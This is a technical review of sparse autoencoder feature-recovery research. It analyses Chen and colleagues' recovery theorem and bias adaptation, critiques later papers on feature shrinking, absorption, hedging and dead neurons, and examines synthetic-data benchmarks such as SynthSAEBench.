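The bias starts at zero, where a random neuron is active on about half of the data, and always stays between −1 and 0. It doesn't change while the neuron's activation frequency is between one in a million and p, so the target p is a ceiling. If the weights stayed fixed and w·x had a Gaussian distribution, lowering a neuron's activation frequency from 50% to 1% would take roughly 84 adjustments, or 4,200 gradient steps.

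One target can't suit both common and rare features, so Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) splits the neurons into equal-sized groups with geometrically spaced targets. With the default of ten groups between 10% and 0.01%, each target is about 2.15 times the next one down, so every feature in that range has a target slightly above its frequency. With evenly spaced targets, the second lowest would be 1.1%, more than a hundred times the lowest.

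### The algorithm in the theorem

The theorem covers a single group of neurons whose bias never changes. The entries of V are independent standard Gaussian numbers, so each feature has a length of about √d, and each row of H has length one. For a random w of length one, w·x is then approximately a standard Gaussian variable, and it stays close to one on most data points during the few iterations that the proof covers. Choosing b is therefore the same as choosing p:

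p = Φ(−b),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

The weights start at random and follow spherical gradient descent. Chen and colleagues multiply the output of every neuron by a factor a, divide the gradient by a, and let a go to zero. The network's reconstruction then drops out of the error, which leaves only x. With u = w·x and activation function φ, each neuron follows

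g = Σ [φ(u + b) + u φ′(u + b)] x,

summed over all N data points. This is the gradient of Σ u φ(u + b), so each neuron climbs its own objective on the sphere, as in the theorems about the fourth moment. Nothing prevents two neurons from learning the same feature. In ordinary training, a feature that the network already reconstructs disappears from the error, which steers the other neurons elsewhere. Chen and colleagues list the loss of this benefit as a limitation.

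The function φ is a smooth approximation of the ReLU whose output must be almost exactly zero for inputs slightly below zero. Chen and colleagues give softplus, log(1 + eˣ), as an example, but it equals 0.31 at x = −1, so it doesn't meet their definition, although a much steeper version does. They leave the ReLU itself to future work.

The proof also fixes the autoencoder's centring vector at zero, so the mean of the data, which is a blend of the features, is not subtracted. With random Gaussian features, the features nearly cancel in this mean. For 65,536 features, three of them active at a time with equal weights, the mean is about 0.7% as long as a typical data point.

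### Statement of the theorem

The general theorem uses three quantities. As before, D_i is the set of data points that contain feature i. The maximum occurrence ρ₁ is the largest value of |D_i|/N over all features.

The feature strength h_i is the largest number h for which at least a fraction 1/polylog(n) of the points in D_i have a coefficient of h or more, where polylog(n) is some fixed power of log n. A feature can therefore count as strong even if its coefficient is large in only a small fraction of its data points.

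The concentration coefficient h⋆ describes how often features make neurons active on the same data points. If two points share only feature j, a random neuron's responses to them have a correlation equal to the product of the two coefficients, H_lj H_l′j. Larger coefficients therefore cause more joint activation. Apart from a small shift in b, h⋆ is the smallest number that satisfies

Σ_j avg Φ(|b| √((1 − H_lj H_l′j)/(1 + H_lj H_l′j))) ≤ n Φ(|b| √((1 − h⋆²)/(1 + h⋆²))),

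where the average runs over all pairs of points l and l′ in D_j, together with three similar inequalities. It is roughly the value that would produce as much joint activation if every coefficient equalled it. Chen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the variance of the nonzero coefficients, but this is misleading. If all of them equal 1/√s, their variance is zero, while h⋆ and every h_i are 1/√s.

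Now let ς and ε be small constants between 0 and 1. Suppose the data satisfy H1 to H3 and V is Gaussian. Up to logarithmic factors in M, p and η, the theorem requires:

- Width: log M / log n ≥ 1 + b²/(2(1 − ε)² h_i² log n) for every feature i.
- Bias range: 1 ≥ b²/(2 log n) ≥ max{(1 + h⋆²)/2, 2(1 + ε)² h⋆², 1 − (1 − ς) log d / log n}.
- Feature balance: |D_i|/(ρ₁N) ≥ 1/polylog(n), and h_i² is far above log log n / log n, for every feature i.
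- Learning rate: log η ≥ b²/2 − log N.

Then, with probability at least 1 − n^(−4ε) over the random features, each feature has its own neuron that reaches an alignment of 1 − o(1) with that feature within 1/ς iterations. The o(1) term goes to zero as n grows, but the theorem gives no rate, so we can't use it to determine whether a network with 65,536 features would pass a recovery threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

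This is Theorem B.2 of the conference version and Theorem 6.1 of the June 2025 version. Theorem 6.1 of the conference version is a special case, in which each data point contains exactly s features, chosen uniformly at random, with coefficients of 1/√s. Since e^(−b²/2) equals p up to logarithmic factors, the conditions become

M ≥ n p^(−s/(1−ε)²),
1/n ≤ p ≤ min{n^(−(1+1/s)/2), n^(−2(1+ε)²/s), d^(1−ς)/n},
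η ≥ 1/(pN).

The conference version omits the minus sign from the exponent in the width condition. As printed, the condition would allow a network with less than one neuron. The general theorem and the discussion on the following page confirm the minus sign, since the width grows as p falls in both.

### The permitted frequencies

The figures here and below are calculated from the theorem's conditions and, unless stated otherwise, ignore logarithms, constants, ε and ς. With n = 65,536, s = 3 and d = 1,024, the lower limit on p is 1/n, or 0.000015. The first two upper limits are both n^(−2/3), or 0.0006, and the third is d/n, or 0.016. The frequency p can therefore be anywhere from 0.000015 to 0.0006, while each feature appears in a fraction 0.000046 of the data points.

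For s = 1 or 2, no frequency is allowed, because the second upper limit is below 1/n. It is n^(−2(1+ε)²) for s = 1 and n^(−(1+ε)²) for s = 2. This limit prevents a rival feature from activating the neuron by itself. The theorem needs n suitable neurons, one for each feature, and the largest dot product between one of their starting vectors and a rival feature can be about 2√(ln n), or 6.7. On a data point that contains this rival, the neuron's response rises by 6.7/√s. The threshold −b has to be higher than that, but it can't exceed √(2 ln n), or 4.7, without taking p below 1/n. The rival adds 6.7 when s = 1, which is above this maximum, and 4.7 when s = 2, which equals it.

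Chen and colleagues omit this restriction from the theorem in the main text but state in an appendix that s must be at least 3. The restriction excludes the sparsest data, which should be the easiest to learn from, so it reflects the proof technique and not a failure of training. The same problem occurs with unequal coefficients when a feature often accounts for more than half of a data point's squared length, because h⋆² then exceeds one half and no frequency is allowed.

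The dimension matters only when d/n is the smallest of the upper limits on p. For s of at least 3, this happens when d is below n^((1−1/s)/2). This boundary is n^(1/3), or about 40, for s = 3 and approaches √n, or 256, as s grows, which is why Chen and colleagues describe a change near d = √n. Below the boundary, the upper limit on p is proportional to d, so in ten dimensions p can't exceed 0.00015.

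Chen and colleagues expect real data to be in the narrow regime because the number of features, n, is much larger than d, but the regime requires more than that. With d = 1,024, n would have to exceed about a million for large s, and about a billion for s = 3.

The logarithms make a large difference at these sizes. Setting e^(−b²/2) to 0.0006 gives a threshold of 3.85, which a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability 0.00006. The proof also requires p to be far above sρ₁(log n)³, which is 0.19 in the example, about 300 times the upper limit. With every unstated constant set to 1, the lower limit doesn't fall below n^(−2/3) until n exceeds roughly 10¹⁷. The theorem describes what happens as the number of features goes to infinity, so its band is at most a rough guide for a particular network.

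### The required width

Higher frequencies within the band require far fewer neurons. The example needs n × n² = n³ neurons, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, at the top of the band, and n⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, at the bottom, where p = 1/n. Chen and colleagues use about 262,000 neurons in a synthetic test with the same number of features. They attribute the gap to the interaction between neurons, which the theorem leaves out.

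The width grows exponentially with s at a fixed p. If each s instead uses its highest permitted p, and d is large enough not to matter, the requirement is n^((s+3)/2). For n = 65,536:

| Active features s | Highest permitted p | Dimension below which d/n is the limit | Neurons required at the highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | – | – |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 64 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
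| 5 | 0.0013 | 84 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 0.0022 | 147 | 2 × 10³¹ |

Strong features need fewer neurons. Suppose s = 10, but every feature's largest coefficient is 0.5, which it has in a tenth of its data points. The number of neurons required then falls from n^6.5 to n^3.5. It can't fall below n³ for any choice of coefficients, because a higher h_i also raises h⋆, which lowers the permitted p.

A larger margin ε requires a wider network. The guaranteed success probability, 1 − n^(−4ε), goes to zero as ε does, so the figure of n³ has no useful guarantee. With ε = 0.05, the probability is at least 0.89 and the network needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ neurons. Raising this minimum to 0.99 takes ε = 0.104 and about 3 × 10¹⁹ neurons.

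These neurons are needed to provide good starting points. Among n³ random neurons in 1,024 dimensions, each feature has one that starts at a cosine of about 0.21 with it, compared with about 0.03 for a typical neuron. On data points that contain the feature, this neuron's average response is 3.85, exactly at the threshold, so it is active on about half of them. It is active on only about 0.006% of the other points. The feature therefore appears in more than a quarter of the points on which this neuron is active, compared with 0.0046% of the data overall. The next update mainly adds up the points on which the neuron is active, which turns it sharply towards the feature.

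The theorem guarantees only the direction of the neuron's weights, so a neuron that aligns with a feature can still be an unreliable detector of it. In this example, a fully aligned neuron responds at about 18 to data points that contain the feature, but it is also active on 0.006% of the others. More than half of its activations would therefore be false alarms. Raising the threshold to 10 after training would remove practically all of them.

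### What one iteration involves

The gradient is a sum over the whole data set, so each iteration is a full pass. The learning rate is also very large. The neuron is active on about pN points, and with η above 1/(pN), the gradient term dominates the old weights, so the update effectively replaces w with g/‖g‖. This is a fixed-point step like the one that cubes the alignments, and it isn't comparable to a minibatch step in ordinary training.

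The constant ς depends on how far p is below d/n. In the example with 1,024 dimensions and p = 0.0006, ς can be as large as 0.47, which gives a limit of about two iterations. With 64 dimensions and the same p, ς can be at most 0.11, and the limit is nine iterations.

Two iterations can still require enormous computation. In the example, with n³ neurons and only the 5.6 million data points derived earlier from H3, computing w·x for every neuron and every point takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ multiplications per pass. A minibatch of 512 points with 262,000 neurons takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹, roughly ten trillion times fewer.

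### Groups and rare features

Because the neurons don't interact, the proof also applies to several groups with different fixed biases. Only one group needs a p in the permitted band, as long as that group is wide enough by itself. In the example, three of the ten default targets (0.01%, 0.02% and 0.05%) qualify.

This extension doesn't establish that groups help with rare features, which is the main reason for using groups. The feature balance condition still requires every feature to appear as often as the most common one, up to a power of log n. Since each data point contains at most s features, all the frequencies are then within logarithmic factors of 1/n.

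For large s, Chen and colleagues rewrite the permitted band in terms of the feature frequency f = s/n:

f ≤ p ≤ min{√f, df},

again up to logarithms. They call the match between p and f neuron resonance. But the theorem never compares a common feature with a rare one in the same data. It shows that a range of activation frequencies works when all features are about equally common. Whether each rare feature needs a lower p of its own is a matter for experiments.

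### The claim to be first

The paper's subtitle changed from "Provable Feature Recovery" in June 2025 to "Theory-Grounded Feature Recovery" at ICLR 2026. In the conference abstract, Chen and colleagues still describe their method as the first sparse autoencoder algorithm to combine recovery guarantees with practical effectiveness on language models. In the text, they also claim, to the best of their knowledge, the first analysis of training dynamics and the first learning guarantee for sparse autoencoders.

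The broader claim is hard to defend, because Nguyen and colleagues' 2018 theorem is also a learning guarantee for a ReLU autoencoder with nonnegative sparse codes. Unlike Chen and colleagues' theorem, it requires starting weights near the features. But its updates follow the gradient of the actual reconstruction error, including the interaction between neurons, which is closer to how people train sparse autoencoders. The conference paper cites neither Nguyen and colleagues' work nor the 2015 paper by Arora and colleagues.

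Arora and colleagues need a separate spectral method to find the starting points, whereas Chen and colleagues use the same simple update throughout, from a random start, and allow nonnegative coefficients. This combination, with a number of iterations that doesn't grow with n, appears to be new. However, the random search is much larger than the spectral search it replaces. For n = 65,536 features and s = 3, the spectral method needs about (n/s)² pairs of data points, or 5 × 10⁸ before logarithmic factors, while the 2025 theorem requires at least 3 × 10¹⁴ neurons.

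## Where minimising reconstruction error misses the true features, 2024 to 2026

Ordinary training moves towards networks that reproduce the data well at the chosen sparsity, unlike the simplified algorithm in the 2025 theorem of Chen and colleagues. If the best such network doesn't have neurons along the true features, more training or a better starting point won't help recover those features.

### Correct directions, wrong activations

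*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses an autoencoder with tied weights, a ReLU, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Each feature is present independently with the same probability q. The features form groups that are perpendicular to one another, and within a group they are spread as far apart as possible: two opposite directions, three at 120 degrees in a plane, and so on. According to the paper's first theorem, a network with at least n neurons minimises the reconstruction error by placing one on each true feature and setting the rest to zero. If h holds the true coefficients of a data point, the activations are then

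z = ReLU(VVᵀh).

The activations can differ from h even though every neuron has an alignment of 1. Suppose the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two nearly cancel, so the data point is (0.5, 0.2) and the activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature appears weaker than the first, which the paper calls feature shrinking. With three features at 120 degrees and coefficients of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the activations are 0.3, 0 and 0, so the second and third features vanish.

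In the first example, coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same data point as the original coefficients. No method could recover the originals, so this isn't really a failure of the autoencoder. In the second example, subtracting 0.3 from all three coefficients leaves the point unchanged, so the sparsest correct answer is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Here the autoencoder misses the second feature and loses a quarter of the point's squared length.

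Neither problem occurs when a point contains only one feature, because the other features have a cosine of zero or less with that feature and their neurons stay off. The paper proves that the true dictionary is optimal in the limit where q goes to zero and nearly every nonempty point contains a single feature. It also claims that this optimum is unique when there are exactly n neurons.

The first theorem and the uniqueness claim are both wrong as stated. A network with 2d neurons along d perpendicular axes and their negatives reconstructs every point exactly, because one neuron in each opposite pair passes on the coordinate for that axis. This is true however the axes are rotated. If the features are the two axes of a plane and their negatives, four neurons rotated 45 degrees away from them still have zero error, but each neuron is halfway between two features, with a cosine of 0.71 to both.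 The true dictionary is therefore not the only optimum, even if every point contains just one feature. If there are three features at 120 degrees to each other, four neurons along two perpendicular axes and their negatives also have zero error. The true dictionary has an error of 0.03 on the example above, so it isn't an optimum. The proof of the first theorem shows only that the errors average to zero, which isn't enough to make a network optimal.

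A sparsity penalty would rule out the rotated network in the four-feature case, because that network's activations add up to 1.41, compared with 1 for the true dictionary. Without a penalty, the training objective of a wide ReLU autoencoder doesn't favour the true features over any other axes.

The geometric condition also limits how many features the theorems cover. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise cosines of zero or less, so in 1,024 dimensions the theorems cover at most 2,048 features. The paper's synthetic test, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, exceeds this limit. Even so, neurons in the test responded to fewer features on average as the features became sparser, which is the trend the theory predicts.

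These results are consistent with the 2025 recovery theorem. It concerns only the direction of the weights, and in the shrinking and vanishing examples the directions are exactly right. Features that are opposite or 120 degrees apart also violate its incoherence condition. Its proof requires at least three active features per point, while exact recovery here requires nearly all points to have at most one. The theorem also doesn't state that the aligned neurons minimise reconstruction error.

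### Reweighting the error

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes weighting the error in each coordinate of the data, with smaller weights where features interfere more. This can't fix the first example, because the error there is already zero in every coordinate. It can make a difference when the network can't eliminate all the error, because the weights then affect which errors remain. On the synthetic data, reweighting brought the activations closer to the true coefficients when the features weren't very sparse, with about the same reconstruction error.

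On Pythia-160M, a small language model, reweighting raised the average interpretability score over 12 layers from 76.1% to 79.8%. For this score, one language model summarises the texts that most activate a neuron, and a second model uses the summary to predict whether other texts activate that neuron. A neuron that responds to a mixture of features can also score well if the mixture has an easily described theme, so the gain is weak evidence of feature recovery.

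### Partial minima

Tang and colleagues allow separate encoder and decoder weights. Their simplified loss, which scores each feature as if it appeared alone, is

Σ m_i ‖v_i − W_dec ReLU(W_enc v_i)‖²,

where m_i is larger for features that are common or strong. It differs from the real loss by at most n²q²C, where C is the largest squared error on any data point. When q is 1/n, this bound is C, so it says nothing. It becomes useful only when q is far below 1/n and most data points contain no feature at all. In their own benchmark, with n = 1,000 and q = 0.01, the bound is 100C.

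For a fixed choice of which features activate which neurons, the simplified loss is biconvex, meaning it is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed, but not in both together. With one feature and one neuron, the loss is (1 − ce)² for an encoder weight e and a decoder weight c. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give zero loss, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives about 0.32. Changing which features activate which neurons moves the network to another region with its own biconvex loss, so Tang and colleagues call the whole problem piecewise biconvex.

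They also bound the loss of the true dictionary by n²μ² Σ m_i, where μ is the largest cosine between two features and Σ m_i is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. With μ = 0.1, as in the benchmark, the bound is 10,000 times that network's loss, so it doesn't show that the true dictionary reconstructs the data well.

A partial minimum is a network whose loss can't be lowered by changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone. Tang and colleagues state that if an encoder can divide the features among neurons so that some neuron gets several, then a partial minimum with that division and positive loss exists. In their example, two perpendicular features with the same m_i share one neuron, and a second neuron is dead.

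This example fails when the features are unequal. Let m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 1, and start the shared neuron's encoder at (1, 1). The best decoder for it is (2/3, 1/3), and the best encoder for that decoder is (1.2, 0.6). The ratio of the encoder's two entries is now 2, and each repeat of the two steps doubles it, to 4, then 8. The neuron therefore turns towards the stronger feature. No partial minimum blends the two features, so the theorem is too broad. But the second neuron still gets no gradient, so no neuron learns the weaker feature.

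To reduce the number of wrong solutions, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, a penalty that pulls some neurons towards known features. On the benchmark, they measured recovery only for the other features, with a threshold of 0.95. Anchoring raised the recovery rate from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. The ReLU autoencoder stayed at 0%. It has over ten times the 1,536 neurons enough to reconstruct every point from arbitrary axes.

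Anchoring had a larger effect on image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Here the average image of each ImageNet class stood in for a feature. With 30 anchors, TopK's recovery rate rose from 0% to 24%. But ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds, so a neuron anchored to one breed may also pass the test for similar breeds.

### A feature that appears only with another

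Suppose v₁ stands for "dog" and v₂ for "border collie", and the two are perpendicular. In 40% of the data points only v₁ is present, in another 40% both are present, and in the remaining 20% neither is. Each feature has a coefficient of 1 when present. v₂ never appears without v₁, but unlike two features that always appear together, they have different frequencies (80% for v₁ and 40% for v₂).

The true code uses one neuron for each feature. A merged code keeps v₁ and replaces v₂ with u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, which describes a border collie with a single activation of √2. Both codes reconstruct every point exactly, but their sparsity differs:

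| | True code | Merged code |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for a dog of another breed | 1 | 1 |
| Activations for a border collie | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Average number of active neurons | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average sum of activations | 1.2 | 0.97 |

An L1 penalty of any strength therefore favours the merged code if the reconstruction is equally good. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this code if, in coordinates along v₁ and v₂, the first neuron has the encoder vector (1, −1) and the second has (0, √2). On a border collie, the first neuron's response is 1 − 1 = 0, so the "dog" neuron is off for this one breed.

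Chanin and co-authors call this problem feature absorption in their 2024 paper *A is for Absorption*. Tang and colleagues prove that if one neuron can respond to all the specific concepts under a general one, an encoder exists that gives one of those concepts its own neuron and leaves the rest to the first neuron. Their theorem shows only that this division is possible, but the sparsity penalty pushes training towards it.

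Absorption also makes measured recovery depend on which vectors are tested. The first neuron's decoder vector is exactly v₁, but its encoder vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with v₁. The second neuron's encoder vector points exactly along v₂, but its decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with v₂. At a cosine threshold of 0.8, only "dog" would count as recovered in a test on decoder vectors, and only "border collie" in a test on encoder vectors.

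The result doesn't require equal coefficients. If "dog" has coefficient a and "border collie" has coefficient b, the merged code reconstructs the point exactly whenever a is at least b, and it lowers the sum of activations by 0.59b. When b is larger than a, the merged code's reconstruction contains too much v₁. Merging would have less advantage on data with many such points, or with border collies that appear without "dog".

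### Too few neurons, or too few active ones

In absorption, sparsity drives the merging. Reconstruction error can also cause merging when the network has too few neurons. Suppose a network without biases has only one neuron for the same data. If the neuron points along v₁, the average squared error is 0.4, because it fails to reconstruct v₂ in 40% of the points. Turning the neuron 32 degrees towards v₂ gives the lowest possible error, 0.15, and a cosine of 0.85 with "dog" and 0.53 with "border collie".

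Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, find that an autoencoder with fewer neurons than true features merges correlated features in this way, and that the merging is worse in narrower autoencoders. They consider it almost certain that autoencoders trained on language models have fewer neurons than true features and that those features are correlated. The 2025 recovery theorem avoids the problem by requiring far more neurons than features.

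*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that having enough neurons doesn't help if too few of them can be active at once. For example, two perpendicular features might appear separately in some points and together in others, always with a coefficient of 1. If the network has two neurons but only the one with the stronger response can be active, the true dictionary gives an error of 1 on each point that contains both features.

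Turning the first neuron by a small angle φ towards v₂ lowers the error on the shared points to 1 − sin 2φ, or about 1 − 2φ. On points with v₁ alone, the error rises from zero to sin²φ, or about φ². For a small enough angle, the total error therefore falls if the two features ever appear together. In that case the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, so gradient descent would leave it if it started there.

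Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this by starting a BatchTopK autoencoder at the true dictionary. The data had five features, each present 40% of the time, and one of them was correlated with the other four. When an average of 1.8 neurons were active instead of the correct 2, the neurons for the other four features each picked up a component of that one. The component had the same sign as the correlation. There was no mixing without correlation, although the calculation above predicts some even for independent features. The decoder bias, which the calculation leaves out, may explain the difference because it can supply the average of whatever is missing.

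In a larger test, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 active, a limit of 5 active neurons caused every neuron to mix features. The trained network had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active neurons, which would rank the true dictionary below the mixed one. A limit of 18 also caused mixing, but many neurons were still correct.

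Starting with a loose limit is safer than starting with a tight one, because training can more easily undo the mistakes a loose limit causes. When the limit started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, the network still learned the correct features, but when it started at 2 and rose to 11, many neurons were still wrong at the end.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a way to detect a wrong limit without knowing the features. Neurons that mix the same features have more similar decoder vectors, so the method averages the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder vectors. In the synthetic tests, this average was lowest at or near the correct limit. On two small language models, it rose sharply once the limit fell below about 200 active neurons. Autoencoders with limits near 200 also worked best for classifying text with a few neurons. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active neurons.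 On one model the average hardly changed over a wide range of limits, so it is better at ruling out low limits than at finding the best one.

The correct BatchTopK limit doesn't prevent absorption. In the dog example, the true code averages 1.2 active neurons and the merged code averages only 0.8, so a limit of 1.2 allows both. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the loss doesn't favour the true one.

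### Dead neurons

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the L1 penalty can cause dead neurons, which are never active and so can't learn, when features overlap strongly, and that limited data isn't the only cause. If two features have a cosine of 0.99, shifting a full unit of weight from one to the other moves the data point by only 0.14. The ideal sparse code can therefore differ greatly between nearly identical points, and a single-layer encoder can't reproduce those differences.

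Their remedy adds two terms to the reconstruction error:

λ₁ Σ w_i z_i + λ₂ Σ z_i².

The squared term favours several moderate activations over one large one and makes the ideal code more stable. The weight w_i depends on the neuron's average activation relative to the most active 5% of neurons. Chaudhry and colleagues compare this method with TopK:

| Data | Active neurons | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, new method |
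|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, strong overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

(The numbers of active neurons are approximate for the new method.)

The new method leaves fewer neurons dead in most cases, but on the language models it always explains less of the variance. On Llama with 32 active neurons, it explains less than half as much variance as TopK. The comparison also favours the new method, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without the extra loss that people normally use to revive dead neurons.

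The reason for the improvement is unclear, but the squared term is a more plausible cause than the one Chaudhry and colleagues give. In one passage, they attribute the improvement to stronger penalties on the most active neurons, but their formula penalises the least active neurons most, because w_i grows as a neuron's average activation shrinks, up to a maximum of 10. They delay these weights at the start of training because the weights could otherwise kill neurons early.

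A live neuron also may not match a true feature, and these measurements don't include how well neurons align with features. Tang and colleagues lowered the loss of an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B by restarting its dead neurons, but neurons can still mix features in any of the ways described above when the loss is lower.

Chaudhry and colleagues concede that limited data probably contributes too. They trained their Llama autoencoder, which has 131,072 neurons, on about 400 million tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. A feature that appears once in ten million tokens would have occurred only about 40 times during training.

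## Tests on synthetic data with known features, 2025 and 2026

When an autoencoder trained on a language model seems to miss features, nobody can tell which of these problems is responsible, because the true features are unknown. With synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can measure recovery directly. They can also test whether training needs all the conditions of the 2025 theorem to recover the features.

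### Activation frequency and width

Chen and colleagues generated random features, put three of them in each data point, and trained autoencoders, using bias adaptation to control how often each neuron was active. They varied this frequency p and the dimension d, first with 128 features and 512 neurons, then with 65,536 features and about 262,000 neurons. Each feature appeared in 2.3% of the points in the small test and 0.0046% in the large one.

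In the small test, recovery was high over a wide range of p above the feature's frequency. In the large test, the range was narrower and shrank further as the dimension fell, consistent with the band the theorem predicts. A neuron can therefore be active more often than its feature appears and still recover it, but the margin is smaller when many features share few dimensions.

Chen and colleagues say these results match a predicted change at d = √n "perfectly", but the tests don't show where the change occurs, because neither covers dimensions on both sides of √n. The small test uses only dimensions above √n (11), and the large test uses only dimensions below it (256). The tests also differ in the number of features and the width.

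Both tests use about four neurons per feature. When Chen and colleagues varied width and sparsity, a few times n neurons were again enough. The theorem would require about n³ neurons, which is 2.1 million in the small test and 3 × 10¹⁴ in the large one.

Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the interaction between neurons, but avoiding duplicates saves relatively few neurons. If each of 4n neurons learned one feature at random, they would cover 98% of the features. Covering every feature this way would take about 700 neurons on average in the small test and 765,000 in the large one.

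Most of the gap must therefore come from neurons that reach a feature without starting as close to it as the proof requires. In 128 dimensions, the best of 512 random neurons has a cosine of about 0.26 with a given feature, and the best of 2.1 million has about 0.42. Training evidently succeeds from the lower cosine. Interaction between neurons may help here too, because features that the network already reconstructs no longer interfere.

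### Co-occurrence and uneven sparsity

Chen and colleagues' method recovers far fewer features once the co-occurrence ρ₂ nears 1/√n, which is 0.088 for n = 128 features. With three random features per point, ρ₂ is about 0.016 by chance, so the tests of activation frequency stay well below that level.

Uneven data are harder. In the earlier example with 128 features in 42 dimensions, where points have either 3 or 20 active features, TopK has to keep the same number of activations, K, for both. With the grouped method (GBA) added to the comparison, the results at a threshold of 0.9 are:

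| Method | Features recovered, out of 128 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 20 | 126 | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 30 | 23.4% |
| Grouped method, suitable frequencies | 128 | 100% |
| Grouped method, badly chosen frequencies | 5 | 3.9% |

The settings matter far more here than the choice between the two methods. In the June 2025 version, Chen and colleagues list the grouped method as tuning-free, but the result in the last row contradicts this. A wide range of target frequencies reduces the risk, but the range still has to include the right ones. The average feature in this test appears in 9% of the points, just below the highest default target of 10%.

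### Good reconstruction without the features

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a much more complete failure. The experiment follows a published protocol for testing when an autoencoder recovers nested features and when it merges them. The data have 256 random features in 64 dimensions. Each feature appears independently in 1 of 32 points, except that in some pairs, one feature can appear only when the other does. Coefficients lie between 1 and 2.

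The protocol defines 165 cells, each a combination of the share of nested pairs, the strength of the L1 penalty, and the number of neurons (128, 256 or 512). Plascencia trained 20 networks from different random starts in each of ten cells. Nine of these cells have 256 neurons. Five of the nine cover all five penalties with half of the pairs nested, and five cover different nesting levels at the strongest penalty, with one cell belonging to both groups. The tenth cell has 512 neurons.

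Training differed from that of Chen and colleagues in several ways. The networks had separate encoder and decoder weights, and gradient descent trained the biases along with the weights. Only the L1 penalty encouraged sparsity. Each of the 200,000 updates used all 262,144 training points, whereas Chen and colleagues used small batches.

A network counted as a full recovery if each of the 256 features had its own neuron, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between them. None of the 200 networks achieved this, and only 215 of the 51,200 possible individual matches across all runs passed. The median feature's best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the cell. Random weights would give about 0.34, so training moved neurons towards the features but left them well short of a match.

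The networks reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In the best-aligned cell with 256 neurons, about 115 neurons were active per point, compared with 6 true features.

Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase because the networks neither recovered the features nor merged them. The test for merging detects only neurons close to a blend of exactly two features. The absence of merges therefore means that training didn't produce the pairwise merging that is optimal in a simpler two-feature problem, but neurons could still have mixed more features, such as ten.

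Longer training barely helped: in the best-aligned cell with 256 neurons, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small batches of 4,096 points gave 0.739 and ran about 64 times faster, so Plascencia used them to train 3,300 more networks across all 165 cells. None of these networks merged a pair, and none recovered all 256 features, which was impossible for those with 128 neurons. Even in the best cell, only 4.6% of the features had a match.

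More nesting had little effect, although it also made the dependent features rarer, from 1 in 32 points to 1 in 1,024. With no nesting, the expected co-occurrence is 1/32, about half of 1/√256, and recovery still failed. So dependence between features can't be the main cause of the failures. But all the runs used the same dictionary of 256 features, so the 200 failures don't show how much the result depends on that dictionary.

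### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* tests autoencoders on larger and less tidy data. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per point. The most common feature appears in 40% of the points and the rarest in 0.05%. Two thirds of the features are specific concepts that can appear only when a more general one does, and many others are correlated.

The standard test uses 4,096 neurons, fewer than the number of true features, on the grounds that real autoencoders also have fewer neurons than true features. None of the architectures recovered the features perfectly. The best neurons detected their matched features with an average F1 of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected, and 1 is perfect.) Classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the data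 contain enough information to detect those features much better than the autoencoders did.

Reconstruction quality was again a poor predictor of feature recovery. Matching Pursuit, which picks neurons one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the data best but matched the features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which subsets of the neurons must also reconstruct the data by themselves, had the best feature scores despite poor reconstruction.

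*SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck is in the architectures and their training, since the data satisfy X = HV apart from a constant offset. But with four features per neuron, mixing features in a neuron also lowers reconstruction error. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) removes this obstacle by giving every method 16,384 neurons, one for each feature.

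They also introduce BeFOND, which has no encoder. It starts with a low probability that each feature is present and revises all the probabilities over many rounds, up to 200 in these tests. When one feature explains part of the data, the evidence for overlapping features weakens. A single-pass encoder can't generally make this adjustment, because each neuron's response depends on only one projection of the input.

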